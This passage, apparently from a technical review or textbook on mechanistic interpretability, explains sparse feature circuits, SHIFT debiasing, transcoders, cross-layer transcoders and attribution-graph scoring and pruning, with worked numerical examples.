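If u rises by 4, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 0.3, the edge has an effect of 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction, because u can also affect d through the attention or MLP layer in between. The algorithm subtracts the effects of those indirect routes, which have their own edges, and then drops every edge below a second threshold, T_E.

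To extend this from one pair of sentences to many pairs that follow one template, Marks and colleagues average the effects over the pairs and treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes. In ordinary text the positions don't line up, so they add up each feature's effects over all positions and treat the feature as one node. Ordinary text also usually has no paired sentence, so they use zero for a′.

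### Features against neurons on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four types of sentence, which begin like these examples: "The parents", "The athlete that the managers", "The athlete that the managers like" and "The secretaries near the cars". The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. On sentences that hadn't been used to find the circuits, fewer than 100 feature nodes kept most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to keep half of it. In the complement test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the behaviour, while hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to do the same.

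This comparison does not cover attention heads. A head diagram of agreement would probably be much smaller than either, because one head carries most of the number signal in the models studied by Ferrando and Costa-jussà and by Yao and colleagues. Marks and colleagues also use "neuron" unusually broadly, for any single coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later needed only about 100 MLP neurons on the same benchmark.

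How researchers rank the nodes also matters. *RelP* (2025) repeats the agreement experiment but estimates effects with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. This made the neuron circuits more faithful, along with the feature circuits without attention and MLP errors. Some of the 1,500 neurons may therefore have been included because the earlier method ranked neurons poorly.

Feature circuits have low node counts partly because each error node counts as one node, even though it is an entire vector that can carry anything the SAE failed to capture. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair to count an error node as equal to a neuron, which is a single number, so they also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate damage. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and kept faithfulness low however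 many features the circuit contained, so the small feature circuits depend on nodes that nobody can label.

Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earlier layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit. This is reasonable for studying how the model handles grammar, but it means that the count of 100 nodes isn't the size of a complete account from the first token to the verb.

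### The price of a diagram that people can label

Someone has to look at each feature and work out what it does, so Marks and colleagues set a fairly high threshold of 0.1 for their case study of sentences like "The athlete that the managers like". This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, which means the diagram they labelled and explained accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour. The claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the behaviour seems to describe the average over the four sentence types, and this type evidently needs more nodes.

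The 86 nodes are still informative. The number detectors are active at the subject and the boundary detectors one position later, and attention features then carry the number information to the end of the clause. The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85 per cent of its features with this one, including many that detect both prepositions and relative clauses, so Pythia-70M seems to treat the two constructions as nearly the same. A head diagram might show the same head active in both, but it wouldn't show that the model uses one detector for "near" and "that".

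Larger models make the labelling harder. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applies feature circuits to garden-path sentences, which are easy to misread at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran away", "the deer" initially looks like the object of "hunted". The circuit for this type had 65 features in Pythia-70M and 182 in Gemma-2-2B. For a second type, in which the noun turns out to be the subject of an embedded clause, the counts were 155 and 179. The Gemma circuits are this small only because the researchers raised the threshold to 0.12 to keep the manual work reasonable, and the counts exclude features that were hard to interpret.

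Features do have an advantage when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Marks and colleagues collected text where Pythia-70M confidently predicted the next token, grouped it by similarities in the model's internal activity, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. The circuit for one group, continuations of numbered lists, combined general features that add one to a number with narrow features that detect a specific repeated pattern, such as a "3" that followed the same word earlier. The circuit for another group, predictions of the word "to", had two largely separate mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and the other for phrases like "They asked us to". These findings are qualitative, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating such circuits an open problem.

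### SHIFT: using the labels to edit a model

If finer nodes are more understandable, a person should be able to use them to change a model in a specific way. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person reads the feature labels in a circuit, decides which features are irrelevant to the task, and ablates them.

The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was male and every nurse was female, so a classifier could achieve perfect accuracy using gender alone. Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M and computed its feature circuit, which had 67 features. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to the profession. One of the 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words like "husband". The features they kept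 included one that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on whichever of these four groups it classifies worst. Gender accuracy is how often its answers match the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
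|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender without using any data that separated gender from profession. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure on neurons but gave up, because they could interpret essentially none of them and had no basis for choosing which to remove. For the neuron row, they instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy. Removing these neurons worked far worse than SHIFT, despite the extra information.

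SHIFT is good evidence that features are easier to use than neurons, but it is less clear whether it solved a hard problem. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this dataset is too easy, because deleting gendered words from the text works about as well. The post's experiment used classifiers trained on another model's token vectors, taken before any layer had processed them. With the gender-related tokens removed, training on the biased data gave 92.7 per cent accuracy on unbiased data, against 89 per cent for a classifier trained on unbiased data. The post notes that this ordering comes from a single random seed. The circuit fits this criticism, since many of its nodes just detect gendered pronouns and names.

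However, to delete the gendered words you must already know that gender is the problem, whereas someone using SHIFT could discover this by reading the labels. The experiment doesn't really test this advantage, because the researchers built the gender bias into the data themselves. A more convincing test would hide the bias from the person reading the circuit, and would preferably use a bias that couldn't be removed by deleting a list of words.

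### What features added to the IOI circuit

Indirect object identification lets us compare heads and features on the same task in the same model. Wang and colleagues showed that the induction heads send a signal about the position of the first "John", but they couldn't tell whether the heads encode it as the word's absolute position in the sentence or its distance from the second "John".

Kissane and colleagues looked for the answer in the features of layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads. Hundreds of layer 5 features were active at the second "John" at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated individually. All three respond to a repeated word, and which of them matters depends on whether the word first appeared before or after "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" comes after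 "and". The signal therefore seems to be roughly that the name is repeated and first appeared after "and".

They tested this without using any features. They first replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a very different sentence. That sentence had other names, filler text at the start, and more filler between the two mentions of the repeated name, but the name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. They then changed only one word, replacing "and" with "alongside", and the model kept 43 per cent. Other replacements for "and" gave between 29 per cent (for "including") and 68 per cent (for "plus"). Replacing "and" should hardly have mattered if the signal were a general count such as "the second name in the sentence".

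The features also show that one of the head labels is partly wrong. Kissane and colleagues followed the signal from layer 5 through S-Inhibition head 8.6 to Name Mover 9.9. The path's contribution to the Name Mover's attention score is

x_attn · W_OV (head 8.6) · W_QK (head 9.9) · x_residᵀ

where x_attn is the output of layer 5 at the second mention of the repeated name and x_resid is the residual stream at the name after "and". Replacing both vectors with sums of features turns this product into a table with one number for each pair of features. Eight pairs explained 62 per cent of the variance in the scores over 100 prompts, while all the entries that involve an error explained about 15 per cent.

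These pairs lower the attention to "John" when the sentence begins "When Mary and John", as the name "S-Inhibition" suggests, but raise the attention to "Mary" when it begins "When John and Mary". So in half of the templates the heads work partly by raising attention to the correct name, which a single label for all the sentences had obscured.

Features also helped distinguish similar-looking heads. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, and the features associated with head 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match than head 5.5. It would continue "A B C … A B" with "C", but often ignore a repeat of only one token. To check, Kissane and colleagues changed real examples of long matches so that only one token matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. They also found that head 10.2, one of the backup heads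 in the IOI circuit, copies digits in text like "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and helps complete web addresses.

Kissane and colleagues relied on the head diagram from Wang and colleagues to know which layers and which word to examine. They couldn't draw the whole IOI circuit with features because their SAEs weren't good enough. Replacing the attention output with its SAE reconstruction left the logit difference roughly unchanged in layers 1 to 6, but lowered it in layers 0, 7 and 8. In layers 9 to 11, which contain the Name Movers, it increased the difference while distorting the model's other predictions. This may be because late layers need a separate feature for every name, and each name is too rare for the SAE to learn well.

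### How monosemantic the features are

All of this assumes that a feature has one role. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The task-related rows below cover the 30 units with the largest estimated effects on each task.

| Units | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
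| Professors and nurses | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher in every row, and features in circuits scored higher than random features. But a score of 62 out of 100 falls far short of a clear label for every node. The raters were machine learning researchers from an online AI safety group, so other readers might disagree more. The raters also tended to describe features by topic ("text about politics") and overlook grammar ("plural nouns"), which may have lowered the scores on the agreement task.

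An interpretable feature can still respond to other things when it is only weakly active. Kissane and colleagues examined one feature, for "board" in a small two-layer model, in unusual detail. At high activations, it responded almost only to text where "board" had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. It had more false positives at low activations. These matter less because weak activations affect the model's predictions less, but a label based on the strongest examples doesn't account for them.

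Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, asked whether the features that dominate a representation are as clean as the rest. They define the dominance of feature i on an input x as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, the first has a dominance of 0.6. Zhang and Wang sorted features by their average dominance and had a language model write a description of each one from examples. A language model given only this description then had to rank three new pieces of text by how strongly they activate the feature. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

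Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8 per cent correct orderings, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap is statistically reliable but small, and it varies with the type of SAE. It was 5.1 points for the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, 1.1 points for the standard ReLU design, and not significant for the Gated and JumpReLU designs. The test relies on a language model's judgement, but Zhang and Wang also found lower purity among dominant features in artificial data where they knew the true concepts.

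In the human ratings, by contrast, the features that mattered most for a task were the clearest, but the two studies measure importance differently. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation. A share of activation doesn't establish that, because a feature with a large share can have little effect on the verb while a small one decides it. The overall level of accuracy is more worrying for circuit research than the gap, because even for the less dominant features, the descriptions led to the wrong order more than a third of the time.

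Zhang and Wang also found that dominant features are more often near-duplicates, with almost the same output direction. In one form of this, which they call feature sharding, two features write nearly the same thing but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Yet adding one feature's direction to the model raised the logit of "aim" by 0.56, and adding the other's raised it by 0.61.

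Sharding a concept into two features can distort a circuit even if both features have accurate labels. Suppose a concept has an average effect of 0.12 on the metric. As a single feature, it would pass a threshold of 0.1 and appear in the diagram. If the SAE splits it into two features, each active on a different half of the sentences, each has an average effect of 0.06, and the concept disappears from the circuit.

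## Attribution graphs built from transcoder features

An edge between two SAE features is hard to interpret if it crosses an MLP layer. Suppose patching on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps activate a feature after it. English surnames might activate the later feature too, and on other texts the Polish surname feature might be active without affecting it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use this example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to show that a measurement on one text doesn't establish how the two features interact in general.

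The difficulty comes from the neurons in between. An SAE feature is usually a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the activations of two earlier features. If q is 0, raising p from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron off. If q is 1, the same change raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1. The effect of p therefore depends on q, and in a layer with thousands of neurons it can depend on almost everything else in the text. Researchers can measure the effect on one text or average it over many, as Marks and colleagues did, but neither measurement describes what the layer does in general.

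### How transcoders make direct effects linear

A transcoder replaces the neurons with sparse features. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP layer and z lists the activations of the features. Each feature has an encoder vector e (a row of W_enc), which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector d (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training works as it does for an SAE, except that the target is the output of the real MLP layer.

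Now take feature i in one layer and feature j in a later layer, at the same token. The direct contribution of i to the input of j is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The activation zᵢ varies with the text, but the dot product is the same for every text. If the dot product is 0.4, feature i contributes 1.2 when its activation is 3 and 0.4 when it is 1. When the two features are at different tokens, an attention head has to carry the signal, so the product also includes the head's attention weight and OV matrix.

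Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked on the same idea at about the same time. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, they argue that a transcoder's own ReLUs don't bring back the original problem, because these ReLUs belong to sparse features, which people can hope to interpret. Each ReLU is also inside a node of the graph, so a signal can travel from one node to the next without passing through neurons that the graph leaves out.

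Ge and colleagues followed such signals in GPT-2 Small, using transcoders for the MLP layers and SAEs for the attention layers. One feature in layer 1 is active inside square brackets. In text like "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature supplied about 104 per cent of its activation at the "1"s and 314 per cent at the "3". These shares exceed 100 per cent because other inputs are negative. The share is larger at the "3" because an inner bracket has just closed, and a closing-bracket feature pushes the activation down.

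To test whether transcoder features are harder to label than SAE features, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample was small and the researchers were rating their own method, but the result gives no sign that transcoder features are less readable.

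The fixed weights also let researchers learn about a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took a feature from the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small and multiplied its encoder vector by the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Polish and similar surnames.

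### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to appear in one layer after another, and each copy becomes a node. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reduced this duplication with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones. The features in layer l read the residual stream x(l) of the original model:

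a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The CLT then predicts the MLP output of layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = Σ W_dec(k→l) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ l

A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model thus has one encoder vector but 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18. Training minimises the squared error of all the predictions plus a sparsity penalty. For each active feature i the penalty is

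λ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where Wᵢ is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strongly active feature is close to a flat fee of λ.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training takes a lot of compute because of the extra decoders. They estimate that training a CLT on one H100, a data-centre GPU, would take about 210 hours with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,800 hours with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. University groups can train CLTs for smaller models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained one with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

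### The local replacement model

The most direct way to use a CLT is to replace all the MLP layers with it and run the result as a language model. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with the 18-layer model, using tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude easy ones. With the largest CLT, the top prediction matched the original model's in half of these cases. That is impressive for a model made of sparse features, but too unreliable to explain any particular answer. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, where the errors grow.

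To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model, which works only for that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its MLP outputs, and the denominators of its normalisation steps.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT features.
3. Hold the attention weights and the denominators at their recorded values.
4. At every layer and token, add the difference between the recorded MLP output and the CLT's prediction, as a constant.

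On this prompt, all the activations and output logits now match the original exactly. The only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold inside each feature.

Even a CLT that had learned nothing would produce an exact match, because the constants in the last step would then supply the entire output of every MLP layer. The match is therefore no evidence that the CLT is good or that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. To measure the divergence, they perturb both models and compare the responses.

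### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on its prompt, with four types of node:

- Feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token.
- Embedding nodes, one for the starting vector of each token.
- Error nodes, which hold the constants from the last step.
- Output nodes, which hold the logits of likely next tokens.

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ge and colleagues delete these nodes before looking for a circuit, since nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues keep them, which shows where the explanation has gaps.

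The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target's input. To calculate w, Ameisen and colleagues follow each of the source's decoder vectors along every route to the target's layer and token. A route can stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads, but it can't pass through another feature. The dot product of whatever arrives with the target's encoder vector gives the effect, and w is the sum of these effects.

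Suppose a feature in layer 3 has an activation of 4, and the target is in layer 6 at the same token. The feature writes to layers 3, 4 and 5. If the dot products of these three decoder vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, then w is 0.6 and the edge weight is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If the target is instead at a later token, connected only by a head with an attention weight of 0.5 that copies the vectors unchanged, the edge weight falls to 1.2.

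A target's incoming edges add up exactly to its input. If the feature in layer 3 contributes 2.4, a token contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes −0.4, the target's input is 2.5. If its threshold is 1, the target is active.

This account has two large omissions. The graph treats attention weights as constants, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. It also includes only active features, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe features for familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are part of the explanation but don't appear in the graph. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", for whom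 the "can't answer" features stay on.

### Where thousands of nodes come from

With the largest CLTs, an average of 88 features are active at each token in the 18-layer model and 235 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These counts cover all layers together, so the smaller model has only about five active features per layer at a given token. But every token brings its own set of nodes. A 20-token prompt has about

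88 × 20 = 1,760 feature nodes in the 18-layer model, and

235 × 20 = 4,700 in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the number of nodes and roughly quadruples the number of edges. A feature can affect only features in later layers, at the same token or later ones. If the active features are spread evenly over layers and tokens, about a quarter of all ordered pairs meet both conditions, which allows roughly 770,000 edges between features in the smaller model and 5.5 million in Haiku. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten.

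Feature graphs also differ from circuits of heads in how familiar their nodes are. On a prompt of the same length, GPT-2 Small has 144 × 20 = 2,880 combinations of head and token, more than the 1,760 features. But the 144 heads are the same on every prompt, so a researcher can get to know them. The features come from a dictionary of millions, and most of those in a new graph will be new to the reader.

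Even with this many features, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku. Haiku, the larger model, has more nodes per token but a less accurate reconstruction.

### How the graph explains 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" to show what these nodes can reveal. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active at the equals sign. Each plot covers every possible input for this kind of problem, so it completely describes which of these sums activate the feature.

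The graph shows several parallel paths. In the path for last digits, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths represent size at different levels of precision, and lead from features for numbers near 30 and near 59 to features for sums near 92. Together, the last digit and the approximate size are enough to identify 95.

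Ameisen and colleagues call features like "_6 + _9" lookup-table features, because they store the result of one combination of inputs. A short argument shows why the model needs some step of this kind. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, here one from the first number and one from the second. Write u(x) for the contribution of x as the first number and v(y) for that of y as the second. Then

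[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

A feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers, because it adds a score for each number and is active only when the total is above a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these use the same four scores as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must also be above the threshold, and the feature will wrongly be active for it. A "_6 + _9" feature can work by adding one point for a first number ending in 6 and one for a second number ending in 9, with a threshold of 1.5. A feature for sums ending in 5 can then add up the outputs of "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and the other combinations.

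To test the diagram, the researchers set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal activation. When they did this to the "_6" features, the rest of the last-digit path weakened while the features for size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. If so, suppressing the "_9" features should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiment is good evidence for separate paths but much weaker evidence that the model added the 9 to itself.

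Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. It weakened the path for size and left the last-digit path alone.

A graph of heads could show which heads bring information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign, but it would not separate "ends in 6" from "about 36" if the same head carried both. This kind of detail justifies a larger graph, at least when the labels are right. Even on addition, Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text alone. They mistook one "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 followed in the examples. The complete plots revealed the mistake, but nobody can draw a complete plot for a feature that concerns refusals or unfamiliar names.

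### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such graphs as execution traces in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. A trace can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

The fixed weights between transcoder features should in principle fill this gap. For two CLT features, Ameisen and colleagues add up the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target and take the dot product with the target's encoder vector. The result, which they call a virtual weight, doesn't depend on the prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight, and many large weights connect features that are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the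 strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

One remedy is to multiply the virtual weight V by the source's average activation, counting each text in proportion to how active the target is on it:

V · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

If V is 0.5 and the source's activation is typically 2 when the target is active, the result is 1. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero however large V is. Weighting V this way removed many unrelated connections from the games feature. It also removes some real ones, because a source that always suppresses its target is never active with it.

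Another remedy is to look only at features from a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections between these features made sense. The connections formed a general version of the graph for 36 + 59, in which lookup-table features feed into features for sums.

The general picture may still miss something about how the model represents numbers. Lindsey and colleagues cite other work suggesting that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The attribution graphs show no helix, only lookup-table features for different combinations. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders "shatter" the geometry, since training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. If so, a graph can give the right answer for each prompt while obscuring the simpler rule behind all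 of them.

The year-completion task that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC allows a comparison with an earlier circuit. A group at Goodfire made a CLT graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" in GPT-2. One feature in the graph is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it suppresses smaller endings and promotes larger ones. Other features promote large numbers whatever the starting year is. Another promotes even numbers after an odd year, which doesn't help with the task. As Lindsey and colleagues note, this graph looks rather different from the earlier circuit, and its features are probably narrow because of how sparse transcoders learn to divide up a computation.

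### Completeness and replacement scores

Because error nodes can hide any amount of the computation, Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of a graph depends on them. The measurement starts with influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix A holds the rescaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

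B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on.

*Circuit Tracing* uses two scores based on these quantities, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines them concisely. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of paths from the tokens to the output that run entirely through features, weighted by path strength.

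A graph with one feature shows the difference. Let the output get 80 per cent of its input from the feature and 20 per cent from an error, and let the feature get half of its input from a token and half from another error. The output counts with a weight of 1 and the feature with a weight of 0.8, its influence. The completeness score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

The only complete path runs from the token through the feature to the output, so the replacement score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Unlike the replacement score, completeness includes partial credit for a path that ends in an error.

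On one example prompt for the 18-layer model, the CLT graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features had scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Individual nodes depend on errors to a similar degree in both graphs, but far fewer paths through the per-layer graph avoid errors entirely.

A low score can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt written in scrambled capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated the refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues also report many graphs in which errors block the important paths.

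Better reconstruction does not reliably lead to better scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* tested a nested variant of an SAE on 300 conversations. Its reconstruction error was slightly worse than the standard version's (0.167 against 0.162), yet it had the highest completeness and replacement scores. In GPT-2, Lindsey and colleagues added a direct linear connection to each per-layer transcoder, which lowered the reconstruction error without raising the replacement score. Draye and colleagues found that training directly on the replacement score gave unstable, noisy results. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reach a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. These are higher than the scores from Anthropic's example, but the models and prompts differ, so this comparison doesn't establish that the newer CLTs are better.

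### Shorter paths and the steps they can hide

More paths avoid errors in CLT graphs than in per-layer graphs, probably in large part because the paths are shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. Each additional step is another chance for a path to hit an error. If 80 per cent of the input at each step is free of errors in the CLT graph and 78 per cent in the per-layer graph, the share of clean paths should be about 0.80 to the power of 2.3, or 0.60, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7, or 0.40. These are close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, though the lengths and the scores come from different prompts, so the match may be partly luck.

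Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) improved their graph scores more than any other change of method. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two types in GPT-2, using transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and found that CLTs were generally better but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train and remain in use. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to trace how a model handles images together with text.

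Paths are shorter in CLT graphs because models often write the same information at several layers. In many transformers the residual stream vector gets longer with every layer, and the normalisation steps divide by its length, so information from early layers fades unless later layers write it again. With per-layer transcoders, each repetition becomes a separate node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaced them all with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. A reader has fewer nodes to label, and a path is less likely to be broken because a transcoder failed to learn one of the features along it.

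But some of the steps the CLT merged may not have been repeats. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and after that Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately activate each other. The CLT graph omits this exchange. If the original model really works this way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though it leads to the right answer. But the exchange could instead be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders, in which case the CLT graph may be more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues leave this question open.

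The sparsity penalty can lead a CLT to skip steps in the model's computation. If c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ is 2 for some feature, its penalty is tanh(2) times λ, or 0.96λ. If the feature also starts writing to another layer, with a decoder vector as long as its existing ones concatenated, the number inside the tanh grows by a factor of √2 to 2.83, and the penalty rises only to 0.99λ. A separate feature in the later layer, active at the original strength, would add another 0.96λ. So when the model computes Denmark from Copenhagen in one layer and then uses Denmark to compute something else, the CLT can have a lower penalty if the Copenhagen feature writes both results. The predicted MLP outputs would be just as accurate, but the graph would be missing the node for the Denmark step.

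## Pruning a feature graph to a readable size

About 4,700 features are active on a 20-token prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most contribute very little to the model's answer, so researchers prune the graph by deleting the nodes and edges that matter least. ACDC prunes circuits of attention heads by rerunning the model for every edge it tests. An attribution graph already contains the size of every direct effect, so Ameisen and colleagues can calculate what to delete without rerunning the model.

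### Ranking nodes by influence

They rank nodes by influence, using the matrix B, which sums all the paths through the rescaled edges in A. Both matrices have a row for each target and a column for each source, and the sum comes to an end because a path can never return to a node it has left. If the graph has several output tokens, the influence of a node s is an average weighted by their probabilities:

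influence(s) = Σₜ pₜ Bₜₛ

where pₜ is the probability of output token t.

Take a graph with one output y, two features f₁ and f₂, and two tokens e₁ and e₂. The output gets +6 from f₁, −1 from f₂ and +3 from e₁. Feature f₁ gets 1 from e₁ and 3 from e₂, while f₂ gets all its input from e₂. Ignoring signs, the inputs to y add up to 10, so the rescaled edges into y are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Those into f₁ are 0.25 and 0.75, and the only edge into f₂ is 1. Multiplying along each path gives the influences:

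| Node | Direct | Through f₁ | Through f₂ | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.60 | | | 0.60 | 35% |
| e₂ | | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 68% |
| e₁ | 0.30 | 0.15 | | 0.45 | 94% |
| f₂ | 0.10 | | | 0.10 | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.70, which is more than 1 because the path from e₂ through f₁ counts once for e₂ and again for f₁. Covering 80 per cent of this total takes the three top-ranked nodes, f₁, e₂ and e₁, so pruning at that threshold removes f₂, the only node that lowers the output.

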